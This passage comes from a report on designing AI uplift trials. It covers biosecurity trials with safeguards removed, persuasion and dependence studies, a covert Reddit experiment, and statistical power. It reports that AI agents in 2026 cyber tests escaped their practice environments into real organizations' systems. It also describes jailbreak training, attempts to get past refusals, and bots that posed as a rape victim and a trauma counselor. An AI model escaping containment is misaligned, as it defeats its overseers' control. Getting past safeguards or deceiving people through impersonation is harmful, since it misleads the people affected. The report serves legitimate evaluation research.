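A prize for success would give participants some motivation, but it could also tempt them to break the rules. A control-arm participant close to a bonus might consult a chatbot at home, and a laboratory participant might hide a spill to avoid losing time. For work at a computer, a modest bonus on top of hourly pay seems reasonable if an assessor can verify the results and the terms are the same in both arms. A bonus is a worse idea in a laboratory, where haste can injure people. If researchers offer a bonus in either setting, participants should never lose money for reporting an accident.

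Penalties create a similar problem. OpenAI warned its control arm that any use of generative AI would lead to disqualification, which gives people a reason to obey but also to hide a lapse. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI for help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion.

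Four is a minimum, but undetected cheating would have to be widespread to hide a large effect. In the invented trial from the start of the report, 30% passed with the chatbot and 20% without it. If a tenth of the control arm secretly used the chatbot and got the full benefit, that arm's pass rate would rise to 21% and the measured uplift would fall from ten percentage points to nine.

### Leaving the trial

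Two people in the AI arm of Hong and colleagues' trial withdrew within 48 hours without having used the models. The main analysis counted them, and everyone else who withdrew, as not completing the tasks. This keeps the arms comparable but gives researchers a reason to persuade people to stay, so someone other than the lead researcher should handle requests to leave.

The last follow-up in that trial took place on August 22, 2025, which was also the last day of laboratory work. That was enough to measure the trial's own outcomes, but not the risk to outsiders, since the worry is about what participants can do months or years later. If most of the manual skill fades within a few months, participants learned less that an attacker could use than the trial's final results suggest.

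Researchers could follow up by inviting a random sample of participants back after six months to repeat one harmless task. Monitoring former participants for signs of crime would be much worse, because it would be intrusive and, with 153 people and a tiny chance that any of them is dangerous, nearly every alarm would be false. Researchers could also provide a telephone number, at almost no cost, for anyone who falls ill or has second thoughts about their data.

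### Which protections come off the model?

Zhang and colleagues left the model's safeguards on, while Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off. OpenAI gave the biologists in its study, but not the students, a research version that doesn't refuse.

Testing a model with all its safeguards on gives useful information about the product the public can buy, but it can make the model look safer than it will turn out to be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists this among the ways developers' reports can mislead. For example, a company might test only the safeguarded version and report a low score, and then someone might discover a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Under the standard, developers should state which safeguards were active during a test.

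A model's safeguards can take up participants' time during a trial. In OpenAI's trial, students spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to get around GPT-4's refusals. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the biologists'. In a second count, GPT-4 found problems in 28 responses to students and 17 to biologists. Both counts include some technical errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

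Removing a model's refusals can also change its other behavior. When OpenAI looked at ten responses from each group, the research version wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more statistics and more readily cited web pages, some of which it had made up. A trial of such a model therefore doesn't measure exactly what a user would get by bypassing the public version's safeguards.

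Lending people an unrestricted model for an afternoon may do less lasting harm than teaching them to get past a restricted one. OpenAI's training covered common jailbreaks so that participants could get the most out of the models. Participants can use these afterward on any chatbot that is still vulnerable to them. The biologists who had the unrestricted model didn't need jailbreaks, as OpenAI notes, and they lost access to it when the session ended.

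The risk depends partly on who has access to the model. OpenAI allowed only the biologists to use the research version, partly because they had less experience with chatbots than the students. Biologists with doctorates are also the people best able to act on a dangerous answer, though they probably knew much of the information already and had careers to lose. OpenAI's other security measures make sense only if the company took the danger seriously.

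The developer of a commercial model decides who gets this access, so it influences which tests happen. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with the study's design and operations. If a model is available for anyone to download, researchers can use it without permission, and no one can take it back.

### Limits on devices, tools and time

Once the protections are off, researchers have to make sure that the model stays inside the trial.

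| Participants | Protections on the model | Limits on use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: biologists | No refusals of risky biology questions | Supervised session at a secure site, up to five hours, phones confiscated |
| OpenAI: students | Ordinary GPT-4 | Supervised session, up to five hours |
| Hong and colleagues: AI arm | Safety classifiers off | Study laptops and phones, during four-hour laboratory sessions |
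| Zhang and colleagues: AI arm | Safeguards on | A platform that logged every request to a model |

OpenAI had the tightest controls. Participants reached GPT-4 through an encrypted connection to isolated servers, which accepted requests only while the experiment was running. The company also restricted which of its employees could use the research version. At the secure site, a supervisor watched the biologists' screens.

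These limits affected the study less than they might have. An attacker would have far more than five hours, but only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, and the typical participant needed about three hours. The ban on tools was probably more serious. For security reasons, GPT-4 could not browse the web or run data analysis during the study, and OpenAI acknowledges that those abilities could have made it noticeably more useful.

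Participants in an eight-week laboratory trial need to look things up and photograph their work, so Hong and colleagues supplied laptops and smartphones. They also put each arm in its own space. Software on the devices and the network blocked email and messaging for everyone, so that participants couldn't ask knowledgeable friends for help. In the AI arm, it also blocked other companies' chatbots to keep the treatment consistent. Participants could use the models only during sessions, and the rules prohibited studying the tasks at home.

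Blocking works only on equipment the researchers control. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to avoid Google's AI summaries by using a different search tab, which depends on people remembering to do it. They logged every model call on their platform but say they cannot rule out model use elsewhere. A few participants found benchmark questions posted in full online. The researchers ended one benchmark early and, for another, asked people not to look at the answers.

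*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats unsanctioned use of AI by the control arm as a threat to the whole comparison and recommends monitoring whether people follow the rules. Logs are the natural way to do this, and they also show how people used the model. In the laboratory trial, total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. But even good logs can be incomplete. Claude's records could not be exported with their files, so the trial's count of uploaded images covers only OpenAI's and Google's models.

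Logs can prevent harm only if someone reads them in time to intervene. A researcher who first opens a transcript in October can't stop a participant from acting in July on an answer they received that month. If the classifiers are not blocking requests, it would be sensible to keep them running so that they alert a supervisor when a request is unrelated to the task. The researchers could then keep their unrestricted model and still notice someone using the trial for their own purposes.

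### When the model itself leaves the test

Confiscating phones and watching screens restrains people much more than it restrains an AI agent that can run commands by itself. During cyber tests in 2026, AI agents got out of their practice environments and into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from July 23 and later resumed them. It discussed the halt in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

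Those tests were of models, while most uplift trials have used chatbots that can only advise. The difference is shrinking, because a hacking trial must now give participants in its AI arm an agent if it is to reflect current tools. Such a trial needs both the protections of a human study and the containment of a cyber test. The agent may carry out a participant's innocent instruction on the wrong computer, so a supervisor must be able to see the agent's commands as well as the participant's screen, and to cut the connection immediately. Participants should also know before they consent that they won't be blamed for what the agent does on its own.

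A developer that suddenly withdraws its model can disrupt any long trial that runs on its servers. If this happened in the fourth week of eight, the AI arm would have one set of tools for half the trial and a different set for the rest, and the researchers couldn't restart because the participants would no longer be novices. Hong and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when new models came out in August and they added them to the trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study, which an outside team can do only if the developer agrees to keep that version available.

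Before recruiting anyone, researchers should settle when the developer can halt a trial and what happens if it does. Their agreement with the developer could say which events justify a halt, whether a problem with hacking agents also stops an unrelated biology trial, and who decides when to resume. Their registered plan could say how they will analyze the results if access ends early. A developer must be free to stop a test that is endangering other people's computers without waiting for a committee. But it can also use this power to suspend a test that is going badly for its product. If it stops outside evaluators while its own staff continue, the company becomes the only source of evidence about its model.

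## What if the participants are the people the AI may harm?

In a trial of persuasion or emotional dependence, the AI acts directly on the participants. Researchers can grow harmless bacteria in place of dangerous ones, but these trials have no such easy substitute, because the change in someone's opinions or attachments is what researchers want to measure. The most they can do is keep the change small and the topic fairly unimportant.

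The ethics are in one way more familiar when the participants are the people the AI may harm, because the people most at risk sign the consent form and institutional review boards exist to protect them. But consent and the right to withdraw work best when participants can tell that something is going wrong. Someone who has come to believe a false claim doesn't know that it is false, and someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot may want to spend more time with it.

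### Persuading people who agreed to take part

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The experiments involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

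The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

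A university ethics committee and a review board at the Institute both approved the research, and all participants were adults who gave informed consent. The stakes were low, since the topics were ordinary political questions and the donations came out of a small bonus. Participants could end a conversation after its second turn. But they did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask them to guess, because most people took part more than once and the question might have affected their later conversations.

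The AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. With that limit, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at noticing them. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A button for ending the conversation therefore does little to protect participants from falsehoods they believe.

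In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

This is fairly reassuring about lasting harm, but an average effect of 1.9 points might mean that everyone moved by about two points, or that one person in ten moved by nineteen and the rest didn't move. A changed opinion isn't necessarily harmful, because some participants presumably learned something true. The false claims are a bigger worry, and the follow-up measured attitudes to the policies, not whether people still believed particular claims.

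### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the main randomized trial of emotional dependence, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and 981 finished. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, though some averaged less. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Regular surveys measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life.

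By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and holidays or the season might explain both. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how much to use it, so some of that difference may come from how heavy users already differed from other participants. The difference was also small, about 0.1 points on a five-point dependence scale for each standard deviation of extra daily use.

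The random assignment gives firmer evidence about how the kinds of chatbot compare. People who used either voice were a little less dependent than people who used text, after adjustment for time spent. The researchers had suspected that speech would be more emotionally engaging.

A commercial IRB approved the trial, and participants explicitly consented to the researchers analyzing their conversations. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support. The researchers checked daily for extreme use and found none; the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day.

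More than three in five of those who enrolled are missing from the results. Some left, and Fang and colleagues excluded others for reasons such as missing the daily task three days in a row. If some people stopped using the chatbot because it upset them, the final survey would have missed the participants whose experience mattered most. The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of week one, so any attachment that formed in the first few days became part of the baseline.

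The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), argues that a platform's users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. The researchers followed this principle by recruiting volunteers. They also used software to search more than three million conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users for emotional content, without any person reading them. This raises privacy questions but didn't change how the chatbot responded to anyone.

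### The secret experiment on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2024, researchers asked an ethics committee at the University of Zurich to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization. One of its four studies would put chatbots into online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee also told them to inform participants "as much as possible" and to follow all of Reddit's rules. The committee had found the main problems, but its decisions, unlike those of an IRB under the Common Rule, were not legally binding.

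The researchers informed nobody in advance and broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. Over about four months, their accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which members award to comments that change their views (both figures are from The Decoder). Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm by hand. They probably could not have judged how an invented story of rape would affect a survivor who replied to it.

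The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended. The two sides argued for more than a month before the moderators told the forum's members, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They had worked with researchers before, but objected that nobody had asked them about this experiment and that the researchers had manipulated members instead of just observing them.

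The university at first defended the project. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said that it had no power over publication, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing such important findings would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had apologized, taken their preliminary findings offline and decided not to publish (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

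The ethics committee then promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. The university also said that the researchers were responsible for the study because the lead researcher had left before it began, which is hard to reconcile with the formal warning.

The experiment may have harmed people who never replied to a bot. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, argued that it had damaged the forum, because members now have reason to doubt that they are talking to people. No individual can consent to that harm for everyone. Asking the moderators is an imperfect substitute for everyone's consent, but it would have given the forum a chance to refuse.

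### Facebook's earlier experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered many users' news feeds so that some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts then wrote slightly more positive words, and those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer. The results caused an outcry when they appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly objected that users had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

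The journal soon attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern* to the paper. Its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that publishing the paper had been appropriate but that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent or letting people opt out. The journal required its authors to follow the Common Rule, but the rule did not bind Facebook when it collected the data. A company could therefore run the experiment and researchers could later publish it without either of them breaking the rule.

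The psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended Facebook's emotional contagion study. Surrence (2014), in *The Problem With the Facebook Emotional Contagion Study*, summarizes his reasons: Facebook hid posts but did not invent any, it manipulates the feed all the time, research is a better motive than most, and people constantly influence one another. Surrence did not accept these reasons as a general case for waiving consent.

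Yarkoni's point about invented content is good, and it separates Facebook's study from the Reddit experiment, where the personas were made up. His point about constant manipulation is weaker. Users who put up with a feed arranged to sell advertising would not necessarily agree to one arranged to see whether it makes them sadder. Secrecy also rules out screening. Facebook could not ask people about depression without revealing that it was studying their moods, and in an experiment of that size even a rare bad reaction would probably have happened to somebody.

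### Does concealment make the results better?

People who know that a study is about misinformation may become suspicious and behave differently. For this reason, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists whose work Swissinfo describes, argue that some misinformation research would be impossible without deception. Researchers might tell participants, for example, that a study is about how people read the news. But Murphy and Greene say that participants must still know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data, and that researchers must take steps to avoid harming them.

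Hackenburg and colleagues stayed within such limits, since their participants knew about the research, though not who was typing. The Reddit users did not know they were part of any research.

The Common Rule sets similar limits. Its exemption for brief, harmless experiments covers deception only if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them about the study's nature or purpose. For other research, an IRB can waive consent altogether, but only if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also give participants the relevant information afterwards when appropriate.

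The Reddit researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made their study unfeasible. That was probably true, partly because the forum banned AI comments and the moderators would have removed them. But expecting a refusal did not justify failing to ask. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the moderators' reply that researchers had already studied the risks of AI manipulation extensively and did not need unwilling subjects.

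Researchers may be able to tell participants that they are talking to an AI without changing the result much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. To test whether this holds for conversations too, researchers could tell a random half of participants that their partner is an AI. If opinions moved by ten points in the uninformed half and nine in the informed half, disclosure would have reduced the effect by one point, and later trials could allow for that difference.

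Impersonation is harder to study openly. An AI that says it is an AI can't also claim to have survived a rape, and a manipulator would have no reason to disclose that it was using one. Researchers could still recruit people who consent to chat with a partner who may lie about who they are. These participants would be more wary than someone scrolling through a forum, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect of impersonation.

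Trials with consenting participants have other weaknesses as evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside a paid survey would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation. Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, although it is hard to explain an effect that lasts for months that way.

A covert trial avoids these problems but has others. The Reddit researchers could count deltas, but a delta might mean only that a member admired the argument, and they couldn't easily ask members months later what they believed. Hiding the partner's identity from volunteers who have agreed to it seems justified when the topic is an ordinary political question. Hiding the whole study is much harder to justify, because it gains realism by exposing people to possible harm without giving them a chance to refuse.

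### Can researchers undo the effect afterwards?

In a debriefing, researchers talk or write to participants after a study to explain what they concealed and why. They should also correct any false information and, ideally, let participants withdraw their data.

Telling participants the truth afterward may not be enough to correct a false impression. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people invented scores on a test of judgment, then told them the scores were fake. People given high scores still rated their ability higher than people given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions can outlast the evidence for them, worked much better.

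Persuasive AI makes correction harder because every participant hears different claims. No standard sheet could correct 37 claims that the AI made up as it went along. But Hackenburg and colleagues already had software that extracted the claims from each conversation and checked them against the web. Researchers could use the same software to send each participant a list of the false claims they had heard, after someone had checked the list for mistakes. A second conversation with an accurate chatbot might help too, since earlier experiments have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories. (The main text of the persuasion paper doesn't mention a debriefing, though a long supplement covers the procedures in more detail.)

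If researchers correct every participant on the first day, a follow-up ten months later can't show how much of the AI's influence would have lasted without the correction. They could instead correct a random half immediately and the rest after the follow-up. The difference between the halves would show whether the correction works, which researchers rarely know about their own trials. But half the participants would keep any false beliefs for months, which might be acceptable for claims about housing policy but not for claims about medicine.

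The Reddit users got something like a debriefing, but it came from the moderators, more than a month after they had heard from the researchers. Anyone who had stopped reading the forum by then may never have found out. Many of those who did find out were upset by the news itself.

Debriefing does even less for emotional dependence, because an attachment isn't a false belief that someone can correct. Ending the trial could itself distress someone who has come to rely on the chatbot. In Phang and colleagues' survey of ordinary ChatGPT users, heavy users of the voice feature reported slightly more distress than others when the chatbot's voice or personality changed. Sensible researchers would tell participants in advance when their access will end, reduce it gradually for anyone who wants that, and check on everyone a few weeks later.

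### Whom to exclude, and when to stop

The simplest way to protect vulnerable people is to exclude them from the trial. A trial of dependence could screen applicants for recent mental illness, severe loneliness or heavy use of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. Fang and colleagues report only two entry requirements, being over 18 and fluent in English. Their results suggest that screening could identify some people at risk, because participants who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent on ChatGPT.

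But screening removes the people researchers most need to learn about. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, so a trial of contented, sociable people could find no harm and leave us knowing little about those users. Guesses about who will be hurt can also be wrong. Among participants who were already fairly dependent after the first week, those with the engaging voice finished less dependent than those using text. A rule excluding such people from the engaging chatbot would have denied them the version that seems to have suited them better.

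Researchers could avoid some of this by starting with people at low risk. If that group comes to no harm, they could admit more vulnerable people for shorter periods, with a clinician on call. No published chatbot trial has compared screened and unscreened groups, so the benefit of screening is unproven.

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for ending the trial for one person or for everyone. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use, but they do not say how much use would have counted as extreme or how they would have responded. Time spent is a crude signal, since someone can become unhappy in ten minutes a day. They could also have used the weekly loneliness and dependence scores they were already collecting. If someone's dependence score rose sharply two weeks in a row, for example, a clinician could have called and offered to end their participation with full pay.

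Stopping the whole trial is a statistical decision as well as an ethical one. If researchers compare two groups four times as the data come in, and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, they will stop about 13% of the time even if the chatbots are equally safe. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks and giving the decision to an independent committee.

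Comparing the groups can also miss rare harms. The nine groups in the ChatGPT trial each had about 109 people by the end. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a hundred, there would be about a one-in-three chance that nobody in a group that size was harmed. Researchers therefore need a way to respond to a single bad case, such as a participant who talks about suicide, without waiting for a difference between groups to appear.

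## How much evidence do these limits cost?

Precautions weaken the evidence from an uplift trial in two ways. Some reduce the number of participants, which makes a real effect harder to distinguish from chance. Others restrict what people or models can do, which may make the result wrong however many people take part. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can calculate how much a smaller sample will reduce their ability to detect an effect, but they mostly have to guess how far a restriction has shifted the result.

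### How many people does a trial need?

*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A trial with 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate would miss a real doubling one time in ten. For a trial that compares two success rates, this formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each arm:

*n* = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

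Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the researchers expect in the control arm and the AI arm. The term in square brackets measures how much the results will vary by chance. The two z values depend on the error rates the researchers will accept. A one-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time when the AI system is useless, and its z_α is 1.645. For 90% power, z_β is 1.282. The square of their sum is 8.564.

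Hong and colleagues used those settings for the Active Site trial. Their simulations suggested that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, so the formula gives 8.564 × 0.3934 ÷ 0.04666 = 72.2, which rounds up to 73 people per arm. They reported about 75, which a slightly different version of the formula gives. They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

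The sample was too small because only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. Doubling that rate adds just 6.6 percentage points, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap, so a small gap requires a large sample. Detecting a doubling, to 13.2%, would take 347 people per arm, while detecting a 15-point rise, to 21.6%, would take only 88. These figures are approximate, especially when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, before they knew who was in which arm. An exact test usually needs somewhat more people.

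The trial would have been too small even if the forecasters had been right. Detecting a difference between the 12% and 27% they predicted would take 116 people per arm.

Other uplift studies have the same problem. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies, some on hazardous subjects and some on ordinary ones. The studies discussed ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial of the median size, with 55 people per arm and a control rate of 6.6%, would detect a real doubling of that rate only about one time in three.

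Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to get a realistic success rate for the control arm. Even a pilot of 30 novices without AI might have been enough to show that something was wrong. If the true rate had been 18.8%, the chance of two or fewer succeeding would have been only about 6%. But a pilot like that would give 30 more people weeks of laboratory practice, and none of them could take part in the main trial as novices.

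### What does a non-significant result show?

A non-significant result means that luck could plausibly explain the difference between the arms, not that luck is the most likely explanation. A small trial will often produce such a result even when the AI system helps.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 12.4%. If AI produced that improvement, the result would still be non-significant about 64% of the time, compared with at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the probability of the improvement from 50% to about 40%.

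With only nine successes in the trial, the risk ratio is very uncertain, but the difference in percentage points is much less so because nearly everyone failed. A standard calculation from the success counts gives a 95% interval for that difference from about 10 points in the control arm's favor to 7 in the AI arm's. The trial therefore can't distinguish a doubling of the success rate from no effect, but it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise success on these tasks by 15 points, let alone the 21.6 that Hong and colleagues had planned for.

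To claim that AI makes no important difference, researchers need to show it directly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and check whether the data rule it out. If AI had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded in both arms, a trial would need 423 people per arm for a 90% chance of ruling out a rise of more than five percentage points.

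A non-significant result can still change forecasts. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the Active Site result, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

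### What security cost OpenAI's study

OpenAI says that information hazards, cost and time limited its GPT-4 study to 100 people, so it could detect only very large effects. The separate comparisons among biologists and among students each had 25 people per arm. For average scores, the number needed per arm is 2(z_α + z_β)² ÷ d², where d is the difference between the arms in standard deviations. With 25 people per arm, d has to be about 0.83, conventionally a large effect, for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 90% power.

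*Principles and Guidelines* recommends planning for an effect size (d) of 0.3 to 0.4 when nobody has a better estimate. That would require 108 to 191 people per arm, or 432 to 764 across both groups. OpenAI would have had to expose at least four times as many people to research on real biological threats. It reasonably wanted to keep that number low, but with so few participants the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

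Some of the lost statistical power came from the number of comparisons, not from security restrictions. OpenAI tested several measures on five tasks in two groups. Because each added comparison raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Choosing one main outcome in advance would have recovered some power without exposing more people to dangerous information.

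More participants would not have made up for the five-hour sessions and the ban on tools, which OpenAI also imposed for security. If those limits made GPT-4 look less helpful than it would be to an attacker, a study of a thousand people under the same rules would only have measured the reduced effect more precisely. A better check would be to have a few people who have already passed the security screening answer harmless questions using the model with and without tools, and see how much the tools improve their answers.

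Spending on security also leaves less money for recruiting participants. OpenAI says most of its costs came from security it considered non-negotiable, the number of participants, and the time each one needed.

### Money, staff and time

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, describes its practical limits in an essay for METR that GovAI also published. He compares the trial's $1.9 million cost with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading biology benchmarks. A benchmark can be used to test new models for years, but he points out that models now beat experts on most benchmarks within months, which shortens a benchmark's useful life.

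The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with the 694 people needed to detect a doubling would cost $8.6 million. The actual cost would probably be lower because, according to Righetti, most costs are fixed, although laboratory space and safety supervision grow with the number of participants. He also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use every model, as at Active Site, but then nobody can tell which model helped. Measuring the effect of each model would require a separate arm for each one.

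Righetti thinks the main barrier is finding good staff, especially people who can run operations. Four people worked on the trial full time for over a year. They had to design and test the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 participants. Afterwards, someone had to search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. He expects later trials to go faster because the team has learned how to run one.

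Even a faster trial would take much longer than a company usually waits before releasing a model. Righetti says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Active Site's laboratory work took eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session.

A model can also change during a trial without a new release. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while the researcher's team was designing a hacking study, the same model began refusing many more requests. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm stays fair, but the result reflects a mixture of the old and new versions.

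### Would two trials a year be enough?

Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, and more often later, while companies continue to test each new model on benchmarks. Each trial would cover several models and show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government AI safety institutes could run them.

Righetti limits the proposal to releases that companies can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds that a model running on a company's servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that with a model that people have already downloaded, so the trial would have to come before the release. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because recent safety classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

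Even on this schedule, a model released the day after one trial began would go untested for almost six months, until the next trial, which would take two more. If the analysis took as long as Active Site's, the result would arrive about 14 months after the release. A one-month analysis would reduce that to about nine months. Righetti accepts a few months of higher risk if misuse is unlikely in the meantime, but that likelihood depends partly on the uplift, which nobody has measured yet.

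Trials of this size would also miss slow growth in uplift. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the control rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need 706 people per arm to detect the difference when the AI arm reached 11%. Trials held twice a year with about 75 people per arm could therefore show no significant effect for years while uplift slowly increased.

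They would be much better at detecting a sudden jump. The same forecasters said that if 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded, they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial needs only 51 people per arm to detect a gap that large. So Righetti's schedule is worth adopting to detect large increases, and with about 90 people per arm it would usually detect a rise of 15 percentage points. But companies shouldn't cite a run of non-significant results as proof that nothing has changed.

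Righetti suggests in a footnote that when decision-makers need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. This would shorten the wait for results, but it would occupy a laboratory and its staff all year. The control arm would need new recruits too, since people's skills and the tools on the ordinary internet change.

Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that nobody can run a trial for every release. They propose that a consortium run one or more large trials, identify exactly where AI helps, and turn those moments into simulated text, audio and video tests for later models. These tests would be cheaper than repeating the trials but would become less reliable as people learned to use AI in new ways, so occasional human trials would still be necessary.

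### Should researchers test for significance at all?

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather watch participants closely and record what each one does at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, ideally with several observers taking notes independently. They also argue that regulators and developers do not currently need one unambiguous answer from these studies.

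The researchers learned things from close observation that a significance test would have missed. Participants said that ChatGPT o1's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work. An earlier version had confused people by inventing details about the equipment, so the researchers suggested that, as a safeguard, a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines.

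Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule for choosing a sample size is less convincing. They suggest dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI system after a failed attempt. If an attacker had a 1% chance of giving up, the AI arm would need about 100 people. But an attacker's patience doesn't determine how often AI helps, and the rule implies that two people would be enough to study an attacker who gives up half the time. Even if AI led to success in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such case among 100 people. They acknowledge that a larger study is better, other things being equal.

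Differences between people are also a poor reason to abandon statistical tests. Random assignment exists to deal with them, and more variation means a trial needs more participants. An observer can see a chatbot help someone past a difficult step but can't see whether that person would have managed without it. Companies do make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model under stricter safeguards, so they need some way to judge whether an apparent effect is real.

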